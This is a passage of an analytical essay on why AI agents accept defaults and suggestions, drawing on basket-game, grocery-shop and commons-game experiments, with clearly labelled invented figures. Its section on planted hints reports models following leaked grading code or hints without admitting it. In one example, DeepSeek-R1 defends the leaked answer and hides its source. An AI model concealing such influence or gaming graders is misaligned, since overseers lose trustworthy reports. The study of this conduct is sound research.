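The suggestions would also have to include some very bad ones. The basket game always shows the fullest cell of the suggested basket, so its suggestions rarely look very bad. Claude 3 Haiku accepted 99% of them, so its curve is nearly flat over the range the game covers, but it might still refuse a basket whose fullest cell held a single prize.

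## Four explanations and what each predicts

In the basket game, o3 Mini and GPT-5 Mini earned at least as much as people when information was free and there was no recommendation, but they accepted early suggestions significantly more often than people did. An agent can evidently judge options well and still accept some suggestions too readily.

An agent that chooses well accepts a suggestion only if the suggested option is worth more to its principal than the best alternative. Real agents may behave more as if they followed this rule:

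accept if V(suggested) + F + R > V(best alternative)

V is the agent's estimate of what an option is worth. F is the weight it gives to words that point to the option, and R is the credit it gives the option because somebody chose to put it forward. The rule can go wrong in four places, and each fault could explain why agents accept bad suggestions.

Under the *no comparison* explanation, the agent never estimates V(best alternative). For example, when a booking site has preselected a room, the agent checks at most that the room is acceptable, then books it. Long reasoning doesn't rule this explanation out, because an agent can write a page about the preselected room without ever opening the other listing.

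The *compliance* explanation is that F may be too large because the agent treats text that points to an option as an instruction. The agent should obey "take the room at the back" when the traveller writes it, but not when it appears in a banner on the site. Cherep and colleagues raise this possibility when they mention models' "overreadiness to treat contextual signals as instructions". The most obvious possible cause is instruction tuning, which trains a model to do what its prompt asks.

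R may be too large because the agent treats the default as an *implied recommendation*, inferring that whoever set it thinks the option is good. That inference is sometimes sound. The default baskets deserved some credit because the rule used to set them favoured full baskets, but a room that a site picks at random deserves none. *Framing the Default* lists this inference among the usual explanations for why people keep defaults, along with saving effort and a preference for leaving things as they are.

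Finally, V may measure the wrong thing. An agent that *neglects the principal's interests* might rate rooms by their photographs when the traveller mainly wants quiet. This alone doesn't explain why it takes the preselected room, since it could just as well pick the other one. The preselection must also break ties, so this explanation predicts the strongest effect when the options look alike by the agent's own standard. Online shopping experiments in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) fit that prediction, since simple nudges dominated when prices and ratings gave agents no reason to prefer one product over another.

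| Explanation | Change that should help | Effect on good suggestions | Effect on bad suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comparison | More reasoning, if the agent uses it to compare | Accepted nearly as often | Accepted much less often |
| Compliance | Permissive wording | Accepted less often | Accepted much less often |
| Implied recommendation | Disclosure that the option is random | Accepted less often | Accepted much less often |
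| Neglected interests | A clearly stated goal | Accepted nearly as often | Accepted much less often |

Permissive wording and disclosure remove a reason for accepting, but they don't help the agent judge options better. It makes the choice it would have made unaided, so it misses some good options too.

### An experiment with invented numbers

Suppose an agent has to book one of two rooms in Lisbon. The agent can open the traveller's profile and read that she sleeps badly. Only one room faces away from the street. The site preselects one of the rooms at random, so half of its suggestions are good.

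The researchers can raise the agent's reasoning effort, replace "We suggest this room" with "Choose whichever room you like", say that the site picked the room at random, or repeat the traveller's need for quiet in the request.

All the rates below are invented. In 90 of every 100 bookings, the agent's fault causes it to keep the preselected room. In the other 10, it chooses for itself and picks the quiet room 70% of the time, as it does in control trials. The change that corrects the fault reduces the 90 bookings to 10. More reasoning and a stated goal also improve the agent's own choices, raising the 70% to 90%. The agent that neglects the traveller's interests differs only in that its own choices are no better than coin tosses until the request mentions quiet.

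Each cell gives the percentage of good suggestions accepted, then the percentage of bad ones accepted. The control row shows how often the agent chose the same rooms with nothing preselected.

| Version | No comparison | Compliance | Implied recommendation | Neglected interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control trials | 70 / 30 | 70 / 30 | 70 / 30 | 50 / 50 |
| Room preselected | 97 / 93 | 97 / 93 | 97 / 93 | 95 / 95 |
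| with more reasoning | **91 / 19** | 99 / 91 | 99 / 91 | 95 / 95 |
| with permissive wording | 97 / 93 | **73 / 37** | 97 / 93 | 95 / 95 |
| with disclosure | 97 / 93 | 97 / 93 | **73 / 37** | 95 / 95 |
| with a stated goal | 99 / 91 | 99 / 91 | 99 / 91 | **91 / 19** |

Overall acceptance drops from 95% to 55% in every column. The agent has become a better judge in two columns and merely less willing to accept in the other two, but you can only see this difference by comparing acceptance rates for good and bad rooms.

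An agent that neglects the traveller's interests also chooses badly in the control trials, where nothing is preselected. The other explanations don't predict this. The researchers should repeat the control trials with more reasoning and with the stated goal, because both changes can improve choices that don't involve a default.

So far, each agent has only one fault. Now suppose an agent both obeys the text and infers a recommendation, and either is enough to make it keep the room. Permissive wording alone leaves it at 97 and 93 because it still infers a recommendation, and disclosure alone does the same because it still obeys the text. Only the two changes together bring it down, to 73 and 37. Researchers who tried them separately would wrongly conclude that neither had any effect.

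A crossed experiment avoids this by testing every combination of the four changes. Each change is either present or absent, which makes 16 versions of the task. Researchers would run each version with 100 good and 100 bad suggestions, and add 100 control trials for each of the four combinations of reasoning and goal. That makes 3,600 bookings per model. Halimeh and colleagues ran the same number of shopping trips in total across six models. At 100 bookings, a measured rate of 37% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so it is easily distinguished from 93%.

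### Why the changes are hard to interpret

Each of the four changes can do more than its name suggests.

More reasoning lets an agent compare the options, but it also lets the agent dwell on the suggestion. Halimeh and colleagues found that high reasoning effort weakened the effect of defaults but strengthened the effect of a label saying a product had the highest customer satisfaction. The stronger response to the label could be compliance or a sensible use of what looked like evidence.

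Experiments therefore need to vary the amount of reasoning separately from its content. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), which isn't about nudges, does this. Inserting a passage prioritizing protection into the models' reasoning made protective choices more likely, while raising only the effort setting, in a separate experiment, had no uniform effect. A booking experiment could likewise insert "Let me compare both rooms" into the agent's reasoning. This would also avoid relying on effort settings, which differ between providers. In the experiments by Cherep and colleagues, 1,024 reasoning tokens (the word fragments in which models write) was the medium budget for Gemini 2.5 Pro but the low one for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

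A stated goal is also an instruction. If a traveller asks the agent to "book a quiet room" and it rejects the noisy preselected one, it may have considered her interests, or it may have just followed her instruction instead of the site's default. A researcher can test this by giving the agent a goal that both rooms meet, such as having wireless internet. If the agent rejects the preselected room just as often, the content of the goal doesn't explain the switch.

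Wording changes both the force of a request and what it implies about the source. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, compared four wordings of a default. One reads "The system suggests" followed by a number. Another describes the number as "shown by default" and invites the model to select whatever it prefers. The first is pushier and also names a source that might know something, so either F or R could explain a difference in their effects. The researchers therefore say their design does not identify the mechanism.

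Two unusual messages would distinguish F from R. One is an order without a recommendation: "Keep this room. We picked it at random." The other is a recommendation without an order: "A friend of the traveller thinks this room is best for her. Choose whichever you like." An agent that complies should keep bad rooms mostly after the order, and one that infers recommendations should keep them mostly after the friend's opinion. The test would have to vary the friend's accuracy and authority separately, as *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) does for its sources.

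Disclosure can also act as a hint. An agent told that the site picked a room at random may conclude that it is supposed to refuse. In the invented experiment, agents would then accept good rooms less often than the 70% rate in the control trials.

### Published experiments that cross two factors

No published experiment on agents appears to test all four changes in every combination, but several test one of them across suggestions of different quality or different kinds of nudge.

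Montero-Porras and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of wording. In one of their two games, a model is one of four players who each take between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared resource. Taking 11 is about best for the group, and the resource collapses if everyone takes 30. The researchers combined each wording with six default amounts. One of these, 26, matches no benchmark, so a model that moves to it can only be following the default. For each combination, they measured the default pull, which is how much more likely a model was to choose an amount when it was the default than in the control trial. The permissive wording reduced the pull of good and harmful amounts alike, as the compliance explanation predicts in the table. But they ran the GPT models with reasoning off and never told any model that a default was random.

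Cherep and colleagues crossed reasoning effort with several kinds of nudge. They also split the results for the discounted row by whether it was the best one. Halimeh and colleagues crossed reasoning with defaults and satisfaction labels, but they prompted agents to select "your preferred product in each category", so the agents had no stated preference to neglect.

The most complete experiments tested people. In *Ethically Deployed Defaults* (2016), Steffel, Williams and Pogacar asked 779 adults to imagine renting an apartment with optional extras. They varied whether the extras were included by default, whether the landlord disclosed the default's purpose, and whether the extras benefited society or mainly his business. Disclosure did not shrink the default's effect, even when the landlord stood to gain. In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues varied both the default in medical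 directives and the timing of disclosure, and the default still affected choices.

Neither result rules out an implied recommendation. Steffel and colleagues told people that the landlord wanted them to choose the extras, but people could still have thought he had good reasons. People told that a coin toss had set the default would have much less reason to infer a recommendation.

Steffel and colleagues also tested the effects of time and comparison separately. Making people wait at least a minute before choosing didn't weaken the default, but asking them to note why they might prefer either version of each extra did. The researchers argue that a default makes people think mainly of reasons to keep it, so spending longer thinking the same way changes little.

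For a person, though, comparing two apartments is nearly the same as considering their own interests, whereas an agent can do one without the other. A version for agents would need two prompts, one asking the agent to compare the apartments and one asking it to compare them for somebody who sleeps badly.

### How several explanations can be true at once

The agent's failure to compare the rooms during one booking could itself result from training that taught it to obey text like the banner. An agent that takes a banner as an order has no reason to look any further, so the two explanations can both be true of the same booking.

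People can also follow habit instead of comparing options. In *'Good Nudge Lullaby'*, de Haan and Linde (2018) gave some participants good defaults and others random ones. The good defaults became random too after 25 rounds, according to *Default options can lead to poorer choices*, an account from NHH, the business school where de Haan worked. Participants used to good defaults followed the later ones more often than the others did, and performed worse as a result. At first they were right to infer that the source was reliable, but that inference may have turned into a habit of not checking.

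*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar pair of causes in agents that favour items from particular websites. Training that rewards choosing better items can teach an agent to judge items by their website, and missing information can trigger the agent's preconceptions about the website. The first cause operates during training and the second during the choice, so both may affect the same agent.

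Testing each amount of reasoning with each wording would help show which fault comes first. If the agent fails to compare rooms because it is obeying the site, more reasoning should do little while the page says "We suggest this room" and much more once the page leaves the choice open. In the invented experiment, more reasoning would then reduce acceptance of bad rooms from 93% to 91% under the original wording, and from 37% to 19% under the permissive one. If the agent simply skips the comparison, more reasoning should reduce acceptance to 19% under either wording.

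Acceptance rates alone can't show whether the agent looked at the alternative. The researchers would also need a record of what the agent opened before booking, like the record of opened cells in the basket game.

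## Whether agents accept because they do not deliberate

The no-comparison explanation is the easiest of the four to test, because researchers can raise a model's reasoning effort and see whether it accepts fewer bad suggestions.

### Reasoning effort in the basket game

Cherep and colleagues ran the basket game with GPT-5 at minimal, low and medium reasoning effort, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet at low and medium. Higher effort was associated with taking the default less often. GPT-5 took it 99% of the time at minimal effort, and at medium effort all three models took it less often than people did. Claude's results were similar at both levels, but it also used about the same amount of reasoning at both, so the comparison barely tests the effect of effort.

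The shortfall at medium effort may be small. The article gives no P value for it. In the main experiment, which used the providers' standard settings, none of the three models differed significantly from people.

Acceptance of early suggestions also fell somewhat with more reasoning effort. GPT-5 accepted 64% of them at minimal effort and 60% at low, both significantly more than the 35% people accepted. At medium effort it still accepted more than people did, but not significantly more. Gemini at medium effort and Claude at both levels accepted no more than people did.

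### More selective or only more reluctant

Taking fewer random suggestions looks like an improvement, but taking fewer defaults may not be, because the defaults were mostly useful. Even so, declining them indiscriminately would lose few points. If GPT-5 declined one default in five at random and then played as it does in control trials, its average would fall by about 2.5 points, which is less than the margin of error on the models' earnings. Researchers therefore can't tell from earnings alone whether the models declined wisely. They would have to check whether the models declined mainly in games with very unequal prizes, where declining can earn more points than accepting.

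The results for late suggestions are more informative. At minimal and low effort, GPT-5 switched to the late basket only 13% of the time, about half as often as people. Cherep and colleagues report that at medium effort the gap between early and late acceptance shrank to about the size of people's, which is 10 percentage points. GPT-5 still took early suggestions more than 35% of the time, so its late acceptance must have risen, probably to 25% or more. If reasoning had only made GPT-5 more reluctant, it would have taken fewer suggestions at both times.

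One possible explanation is that GPT-5 at minimal effort keeps whichever basket it has first, which is the suggested basket if the suggestion comes early and its own choice if the suggestion comes late. More reasoning would then make it less likely to keep the first basket in either case, as the no-comparison explanation predicts. This remains a guess because the published rates don't separate good suggestions from bad ones at each level of effort.

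The results for the discounted row can be split by whether that row was the best one. When it was, all three models always looked there first, at every effort level. When it was not, GPT-5 looked there first less often with each increase in effort, so it became more selective. Gemini 2.5 Pro became less selective between low and medium effort, when it looked there first more often, and significantly more often than people did.

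### What the extra reasoning costs

In the default trials, GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much at low reasoning effort as at minimal, and about 100 times as much at medium. At low effort it used roughly 200 to 500 reasoning tokens per decision, and each default trial takes 1 to 12 decisions. Cherep and colleagues estimate that a company whose agents make thousands of decisions a day could pay hundreds or thousands of dollars a month to reduce their sensitivity to the human level, which is still considerable.

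Extra reasoning is not always worth the cost. If low reasoning effort raises the cost of the suggestion trials by about the same factor as it does for the default trials, a developer would pay nearly 30 times as much to reduce GPT-5's acceptance of random suggestions from 64% to 60%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's costs also count against the no-comparison explanation. The model cost about three times as much to run with a default as without one. Accepting a default ends the game after one decision, so a model that accepted without thinking should have become cheaper. Gemini apparently reasoned a good deal about the offer, as Cherep and colleagues also suspect, yet in the main experiment it took the default about as often as people did.

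o3 Mini and GPT-5 Mini, which accepted nearly every default and too many random suggestions, are reasoning models too, meaning that their developers trained them to work through a problem before answering. Being able to deliberate was clearly not enough.

### Asking for step-by-step reasoning

Before models had effort settings, developers who wanted more reasoning asked for it in the prompt. Such requests had little effect in the basket game. Four models accepted an average of 100% of defaults, after rounding, across the three prompting conditions, so each must have accepted at least 98% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. By the same arithmetic, Claude 3 Haiku must have accepted at least 95% of random early suggestions with that prompt.

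These results are weaker evidence about deliberation than those from the effort settings. Even when the prompt asks for reasoning, a model can call the function that accepts a basket without first writing any out, and an older model that does write out its reasoning may reason badly. The prompt is best seen as an easy remedy that did not work.

### The grocery store

Halimeh and colleagues tested how reasoning affected newer models in their simulated grocery store, adapted from an experiment that Ingendahl and colleagues ran with people in 2021. Someone planning a meal for friends made the request, and the six product categories were tomatoes, bananas, bread, coffee beans, milk and pasta. Every product had a picture and a short description. Before confirming, the agent saw a summary page and could change its choices.

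There were 600 agents for each of the six models, or 3,600 agents making 21,600 choices in total. A third of the agents saw a neutral shop, a third found one product in each category already selected, and a third saw one product in each category labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction. In every group, half the agents had reasoning switched off and half had it set to high.

High reasoning reduced uptake of preselected products from 92% to 86%, roughly halving the odds that agents kept them. But uptake of labelled products rose from 96% to 98%, so reasoning didn't make these agents reluctant to accept things in general.

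Halimeh and colleagues explain the difference with dual-process theory, which divides human thinking into fast, automatic thinking and slow, reflective thinking. On this account, reflection weakens a default, which works automatically, and strengthens a label, which works only on someone who thinks about it. The theory fits the averages well but the individual models less well, as the table shows. The last column comes from a preliminary test in which the researchers asked the same models to count letters in words, to check that the reasoning setting had an effect.

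| Model | Kept the preselected product (reasoning off → high) | Took the labelled product (off → high) | Counted letters correctly (off → high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84% → 73% | 99.7% → 98.8% | 77% → 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 89% → 88% | 91% → 99% | 33% → 96% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% → 48% | 98% → 98% | 99% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93% → 88% | 83% → 86% | 74% → 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% → 90% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
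| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% → 99% | 97% → nearly 100% | 100% → 100% |

(The label figures for the two Gemini models are worked out from the published regression coefficients.)

Gemini 3.5 Flash alone accounts for about two thirds of the total drop in the first column. With reasoning, it chose the preselected product 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected without a nudge. This is the experiment's best evidence that reasoning can remove a default's effect entirely, since it is the result we would expect if the agent compared the two products and ignored the preselection. If the agent had come to distrust preselected products, its rate would have fallen well below 50%. The shop has no right answers, so nobody can check whether it chose better.

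Of the other five models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite kept the default somewhat less often, and the remaining three hardly changed. The rise for labels comes mainly from GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4 took labelled products slightly less often with high reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took every labelled product at both settings, so its rate could not rise.

Halimeh and colleagues noticed afterwards that reasoning weakened the effect of defaults mostly in the larger models and strengthened the effect of labels mostly in the smaller ones. They treat this pattern as tentative, which seems right with only three models of each size.

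### Did the setting change how much the models deliberated?

The letter-counting test was meant to show that high reasoning produces real deliberation. Each model answered five questions, such as how many times "w" appears in the invented word "waspbewwy", 100 times at each setting. Overall accuracy rose from 80% to 99%.

The researchers also checked whether the models had spelled the words out letter by letter. With reasoning off, the two OpenAI models almost never did, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did in all of its visible answers and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 87%. With reasoning set to high, every model did in most of its hidden traces, the text a reasoning model writes before its answer. Switching reasoning off therefore mostly moved the Claude models' deliberation into the answer. Halimeh and colleagues conclude that the flat results for Claude in the shop don't show that deliberation is irrelevant,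 since the amount of deliberation may have differed little between the two settings.

The Claude models may have deliberated at both settings, but that wouldn't support the explanation that agents accept defaults because they don't compare options. The models kept at least 90% of preselected products at both settings, so if they deliberated at both, a lack of deliberation itself can't explain why they kept them.

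The strength of the reasoning setting also doesn't explain why the other models differed. With high reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini gained 63 percentage points on the letters, the most of any model, but kept the default as often as before. Gemini 3.5 Flash gained only 1 point on the letters but changed most in the shop. The amount of reasoning doesn't explain the difference either, at least as measured on the letters, where Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite both used a median of about 280 reasoning tokens.

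What the models reasoned about may matter more. An agent can reason about how to operate the page, or about whether the coffee already in the basket is good enough, without considering the other coffee. Traces from the shop might show which agents did this, but the published analysis covers only the letter counting.

### Looking without comparing

The basket game gives a more direct record of deliberation, because the researchers logged every cell that an agent opened. If agents accept suggestions because they generally don't bother to look, the agents that open few cells on their own should accept most readily.

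The idea that agents accept defaults because they do not deliberate fits GPT-3.5 Turbo, which almost never opened a cell and took nearly every default. It does not fit GPT-4o Mini, which opened many cells and still took every default. In the preprint, Cherep and colleagues report that the model tended to open cells in multiples of five, as if it were uncovering whole rows or columns.

How much an agent searches without a suggestion is a poor guide to how readily it accepts one. The preprint compares each model's searching with people's using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, D. This is the largest gap, across all numbers of cells, between the share of games in which the model opened at most that many cells and the same share for people. D is 0 if the two patterns match and 1 if they don't overlap. In the control trials of the suggestion game, with the plain instructions, D was 0.98 for GPT-4o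 Mini and 0.19 for Claude 3 Haiku. Haiku's searching was not significantly different from people's, but it still took almost every random early suggestion.

An agent can also open cells without comparing baskets. By the bell curve used earlier, a player who opened every cell in every table and took the best basket would average about 152 points after the deductions for opening cells, or more if the prizes had unequal values. GPT-4o Mini scored only 143, so it must have opened uninformative cells, made poor use of what it saw, or both.

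People spread their searches evenly over the table, but Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku favoured the columns on the left, and Haiku also tended to open cells along a diagonal. Searching along a diagonal reveals a different prize in each basket, which is a poor way to compare baskets unless the prizes have similar values.

These results are still consistent with a narrower version of the no-comparison explanation: an agent may search when it has to choose for itself but stop once somebody offers it an option. GPT-4o Mini must have done this with defaults, since it accepted them before opening anything. Accepting them was also sensible, since it raised the model's average by more than 36 points.

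The same model's switches to worse baskets after late suggestions are harder to excuse. By then it had usually opened many cells and had much of the information it needed to compare baskets, so the problem was how it used that information.

A proper test of the narrower version would compare the number of cells each agent opened after an early suggestion with the number it opened in its control trials. If the agent stops looking when a suggestion appears, the count should fall sharply. If it opens as many cells as before and still takes the suggested basket, something other than a lack of deliberation explains its choice. The logs needed for this comparison should already exist.

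### What models do with planted hints

Exam questions, unlike choices between groceries, have right answers, so experiments with them can show what happens when a model does deliberate and the suggestion is wrong. Researchers give a model a multiple-choice question with a hint that points to one of the answers, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours (A), or a piece of code that seems to reveal how the answer will be graded. If the model changes its answer to the hinted one, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

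Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave twelve open-weight reasoning models 498 questions with six types of hints. The hints changed the models' answers in 10,276 of about 35,900 attempts, or 29%. All of these models reason at length before answering, so deliberation did not stop them from following hints fairly often.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran a similar experiment with thirty models, including several from 2026. Anthropic had written in its recent models' documentation that such tests no longer worked because the models hardly used the hints. Redwood Research found that every Claude model still followed them, though newer ones did so less. GPT-5.6 and the latest Gemini Flash models followed wrong hints most often of the thirty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly stopped following a user's stated opinion, but it still followed some other hints. It chose a wrong option 24% of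 the time when a small black square marked that option, after ten examples in which the square had marked the right one.

All thirty models followed correct hints more often than wrong ones, so their acceptance was somewhat selective. But the difference probably overstates how well they judged the hints. A correct hint can change an answer only if the model got the question wrong without it. When Redwood Research asked those questions five times without a hint, the models answered about 41% of them correctly at least once, so some of the apparent acceptance of correct hints came simply from answering again. Nearly all the models also followed wrong hints more often on harder questions, perhaps because they were less sure of their own answers.

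### Whether the reasoning admits it

A model that has followed a hint doesn't always mention it. In Young's experiment, the reasoning acknowledged the hint for 40% to 90% of changed answers, depending on the model. Chen and colleagues had earlier found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Using a simple keyword count, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the hidden traces but only 28.6% of the visible answers, so someone who reads only an agent's final explanation will usually not see that a hint influenced it.

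A model can compare the options thoroughly and still choose the one a hint points to, as DeepSeek-R1 does in one transcript from Redwood Research. The question concerns an 87-year-old woman who understands her condition and refuses insulin. In its hidden reasoning, the model repeatedly concludes that doctors should respect her refusal. It also notices a line of leaked grading code that marks a different option as correct, remarks that it shouldn't rely on this, and ends its reasoning by choosing to respect her refusal. It then gives the leaked answer, which is to ask a court to appoint a guardian, and defends it at length without mentioning the code.

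People and models can disagree about what counts as an admission even when they have the full text. Claude Opus 4.8 judged that DeepSeek-R1 had acknowledged relying on the code, while Claude 3 Opus judged that it had not. The choice of judge may be one reason Redwood Research could not reproduce the earlier figures for DeepSeek-R1. Young also found that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 13 percentage points apart. For many of the newest models, researchers also see only a summary of the reasoning.

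One result held for all thirty models despite these problems. Their reasoning acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, by a median of 34 percentage points. The gap was still 21 points when the judge checked only whether the reasoning mentioned the hint, and 19 points after Redwood Research removed the questions that models sometimes answered correctly on their own.

If agents treat defaults in the same way, an agent that keeps whatever a shop has preselected would mention the preselection in its trace more often when it was a bad choice than when it was a good one. A developer who counted those mentions would conclude that the agent relies on defaults mainly when they are bad, even if it relied on all of them equally. A better test would be to run the same purchase with the other product preselected and see whether the agent's choice changes.

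## Whether agents treat suggestions as instructions

Reasoning models still follow many bad suggestions, so the problem may be how much weight they give a suggestion rather than how long they think about it. According to the compliance explanation, they tend to do whatever the text in their context suggests, even if it isn't an instruction.

Training could produce this habit. A base model is trained to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents, so it continues a prompt but doesn't reliably follow the instructions in it. Instruction tuning then trains the model on requests paired with good responses. If few of these examples involve weighing a proposal and rejecting it, the model could learn to act on anything proposed in a prompt, not just on instructions.

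The basket game's suggestions are easy to mistake for instructions. "Consider basket 6 - it has 8 A prizes!" is grammatically an order, but only to consider the basket, so a model that looks at basket 6 and then takes basket 2 has fully obeyed it. The default is even less of an instruction, because it is phrased as a question ("Do you want to choose basket 3?").

### Obeying, agreeing and repeating

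Sycophancy and compliance can both lead a model to do what a prompt suggests, but a sycophantic model sides with a person's view, while a compliant one acts on text whether or not it expresses anyone's view. In the preprint, Cherep and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible cause of their results. In the later article, they call it related but distinct, because the nudges were part of the task and no user had stated an opinion.

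Researchers also use "sycophancy" to mean several different things. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) separates substantive sycophancy, where a user's view changes the model's judgement, from social sycophancy, which covers praise, validation and similar behavior. Only substantive sycophancy could explain why an agent books the wrong room, since social sycophancy mostly concerns politeness. When the researchers had a model politely rewrite comments telling people they were in the wrong, 98% of the rewrites kept the verdict, but the rewrites scored much higher than the originals on common measures of social sycophancy.

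*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts agreement with a wrong claim as sycophantic only if the model gives the right answer when the prompt is neutral. Without this condition, a model that relied on the user's claim because it didn't know the answer would also count as sycophantic.

Young tested six types of planted hint. The user's opinion was one of the two most influential, but hints that expressed no user opinion also changed many answers. The least influential was a pattern in the order of the answers, which added no text. This is roughly what we would expect if models comply with text, although the hints also differed in how informative they seemed.

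A model might also repeat a number simply because it appears in the prompt. Language models often reuse recent text, so "26" could become a more likely answer even if it isn't presented as a suggestion. To distinguish repetition from compliance, researchers need to keep the number in the prompt and change the words around it.

### Four wordings of the same default

Montero-Porras and colleagues did this with seven models: Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, Llama 3.3, GPT-5.1 and three sizes of GPT-5.4. Each model played two games in which a player's interests conflict with the group's.

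In the resource game described earlier, four players each take up to 30 tokens. Each token pays 2.3 points, minus 0.025 points for every token the group takes. The group earns the most when each player takes about 11 tokens. If all four maximise their own earnings, they settle at about 18 each, where no player can earn more by changing only their own take. The researchers tested defaults of 0, 11, 18, 23, 26 and 30.

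In the threshold game, each of the four players has 50 units of money in a private account and contributes between 0 and 30 to a public one. If the contributions total at least 60, everyone keeps their whole private account; otherwise they keep only 10% of it. A fair share is 15, and the defaults were 0, 15 and 30.

In both games, the model made a single choice without being told what the others had done. In the control trials, it was given only the rules. In the other trials, the rules ended with a line such as "Your extraction this round: 26." and one of four sentences about that number.

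The researchers didn't have to play each game hundreds of times to see how often a model chose 26. Before a model writes each token, it calculates how probable every possible token is, and the researchers read off these probabilities. The default pull is then

default pull = P(number, with the default) − P(number, in the control trial)

As an invented example, suppose a model writes 26 as two tokens, a 2 and then a 6. In the control trial, the 2 has a probability of 0.50 and the 6, given the 2, has a probability of 0.04, so the probability of 26 is 0.50 × 0.04 = 0.02. With 26 as the default, these rise to 0.95 and 0.98, so the probability of 26 is 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 0.93. The default pull is the difference, 0.93 − 0.02 = 0.91. A pull of 0 means the default made no difference, and a negative pull means the default number became less likely.

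The table gives the average pull across models and defaults.

| Sentence after the default | Times the number appears | Resource game | Threshold game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This value is pre-selected for you; you can change it if you want." | 1 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| "The value 26 has been pre-filled; you may keep it or choose another." | 2 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| "A value of 26 is shown by default; select whatever number you prefer." | 2 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
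| "The system suggests 26; choose your preferred number." | 2 | 0.70 | 0.32 |

The third sentence, which Montero-Porras and colleagues call permissive, has the weakest effect in both games. It contains the number twice, as do the second and fourth sentences, while the first contains it only once. A model that merely repeated numbers from its prompt would not respond this way, so repetition can't be the whole explanation.

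Repetition of the number may still explain part of the effect. The first two sentences mean nearly the same thing, but the second repeats the number, and its pull in the resource game is 0.17 higher. To measure repetition alone, researchers could mention the number in a line unrelated to the choice, such as "You are participant 26."

Permissive wording reduced the pull by 0.11 in the resource game and 0.26 in the threshold game compared with the first sentence. Compared with the second sentence, which prints the number as often as the permissive wording does, it reduced the pull by about 0.29 and 0.28. These averages don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that permissive wording reduced the pull more in the resource game.

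### What the wordings do and don't isolate

The labels make the results about compliance seem clearer than they are. Montero-Porras and colleagues call the fourth sentence instructive, but it says that the system suggests 26 and then tells the model to choose for itself, in nearly the same words as the permissive sentence. The two sentences differ mainly in whether the system "suggests" the number or merely shows it.

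The system's suggestion also influenced models no more than the plain statement that the value "has been pre-filled", and in the threshold game it influenced them less. If models responded mainly to how much a sentence sounds like an order, we would expect the suggestion to influence them more.

A direct order, such as "Take 26", would have been a useful comparison. A model that took 26 as often after "This value is pre-selected" as after the order would be treating the default as a command, while one that took it far more often after the order would evidently be responding to the two differently.

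The location of the default matters too. It came at the end of the game's instructions, and a separate message to the models read, "You must abide by the following instructions." A model could understandably mistake "Your extraction this round: 26." for one of those instructions. A banner on a booking site appears among text the traveller didn't write, so an agent has less reason to take it as an order.

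### The default of 26

The pull differs greatly between models, which the average doesn't show. This table gives each model's probability of taking 26 when that was the default, before subtracting its probability in the control trial.

| Model | Pre-selected | Pre-filled | Permissive | System suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98% | 92% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27% | 88% | 50% | 38% |
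| GPT-5.4 mini | 90% | 99% | no usable result | no usable result |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 33% | 86% | 71% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 27% | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 | 62% | 99% | 49% | 100% |

GPT-5.1 comes closest to always complying, since it took the default of 26 almost every time under all four wordings. But when the default was 18, the permissive wording reduced its probability of taking the default to 22%. Qwen3.5's probability of taking the default ranged from 90% to 0% depending on the wording. The permissive wording was not the least effective for every model, since GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 nano were more likely to take 26 under it than under the first wording.

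Llama 3.3 is the clearest exception to the pattern of accepting defaults indiscriminately. It almost never accepted a default of 26. It accepted a default of 18 at least 99% of the time under three of the four wordings, but never under the fourth, permissive wording. Llama apparently responded to both the wording and the number, which a habit of obeying any text would not explain.

Taking 26 tokens can be an excellent choice for one selfish player, although Montero-Porras and colleagues call it "indefensible" because no benchmark recommends it. It is bad for the group, since each player loses about 8 points if everyone does it. But if the other three players take Y tokens between them, the most profitable amount for the fourth is 46 − Y/2, which is 26 when the others average about 13 each. People who played an earlier version of the game without a default took 14.4 on average. Against three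 such players, taking 26 earns 14.8 points, just below the maximum of 14.9.

A model that takes 26 may therefore have considered the payoffs. The default still caused any increase over the control trial, but perhaps by drawing the model's attention to a number it could justify.

### Differences between the games

For several models, the pull differed between the two games, though it should be similar if a model simply obeys text. Under the first wording, GPT-5.4 had an average pull of 0.63 in the resource game and 0.04 in the threshold game, while Llama 3.3 had 0.35 in the resource game and 0.97 in the threshold game. Gemma 4 had a pull of nearly 1 in the resource game when the system suggested a number, but no wording had any effect on its choices in the threshold game.

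The researchers also ran versions in which the only allowed answers were 0, 15 and 30. The model saw the same kind of default, but the default had less effect in both games. The researchers suggest that with three options instead of 31, each option has a stronger justification, so the default matters less. Again, how the model evaluates the options seems to affect how far it follows the text.

The models responded more than people to the default that favoured the group and less to the one that favoured the player. In the earlier experiment, the group-favouring default of 11 reduced the average amount people took in the first round by 1.5 tokens, while the models' average moved by 5.5. The player-favouring default of 23 raised people's average by 5.4 tokens, while the models' average moved by 3.3.

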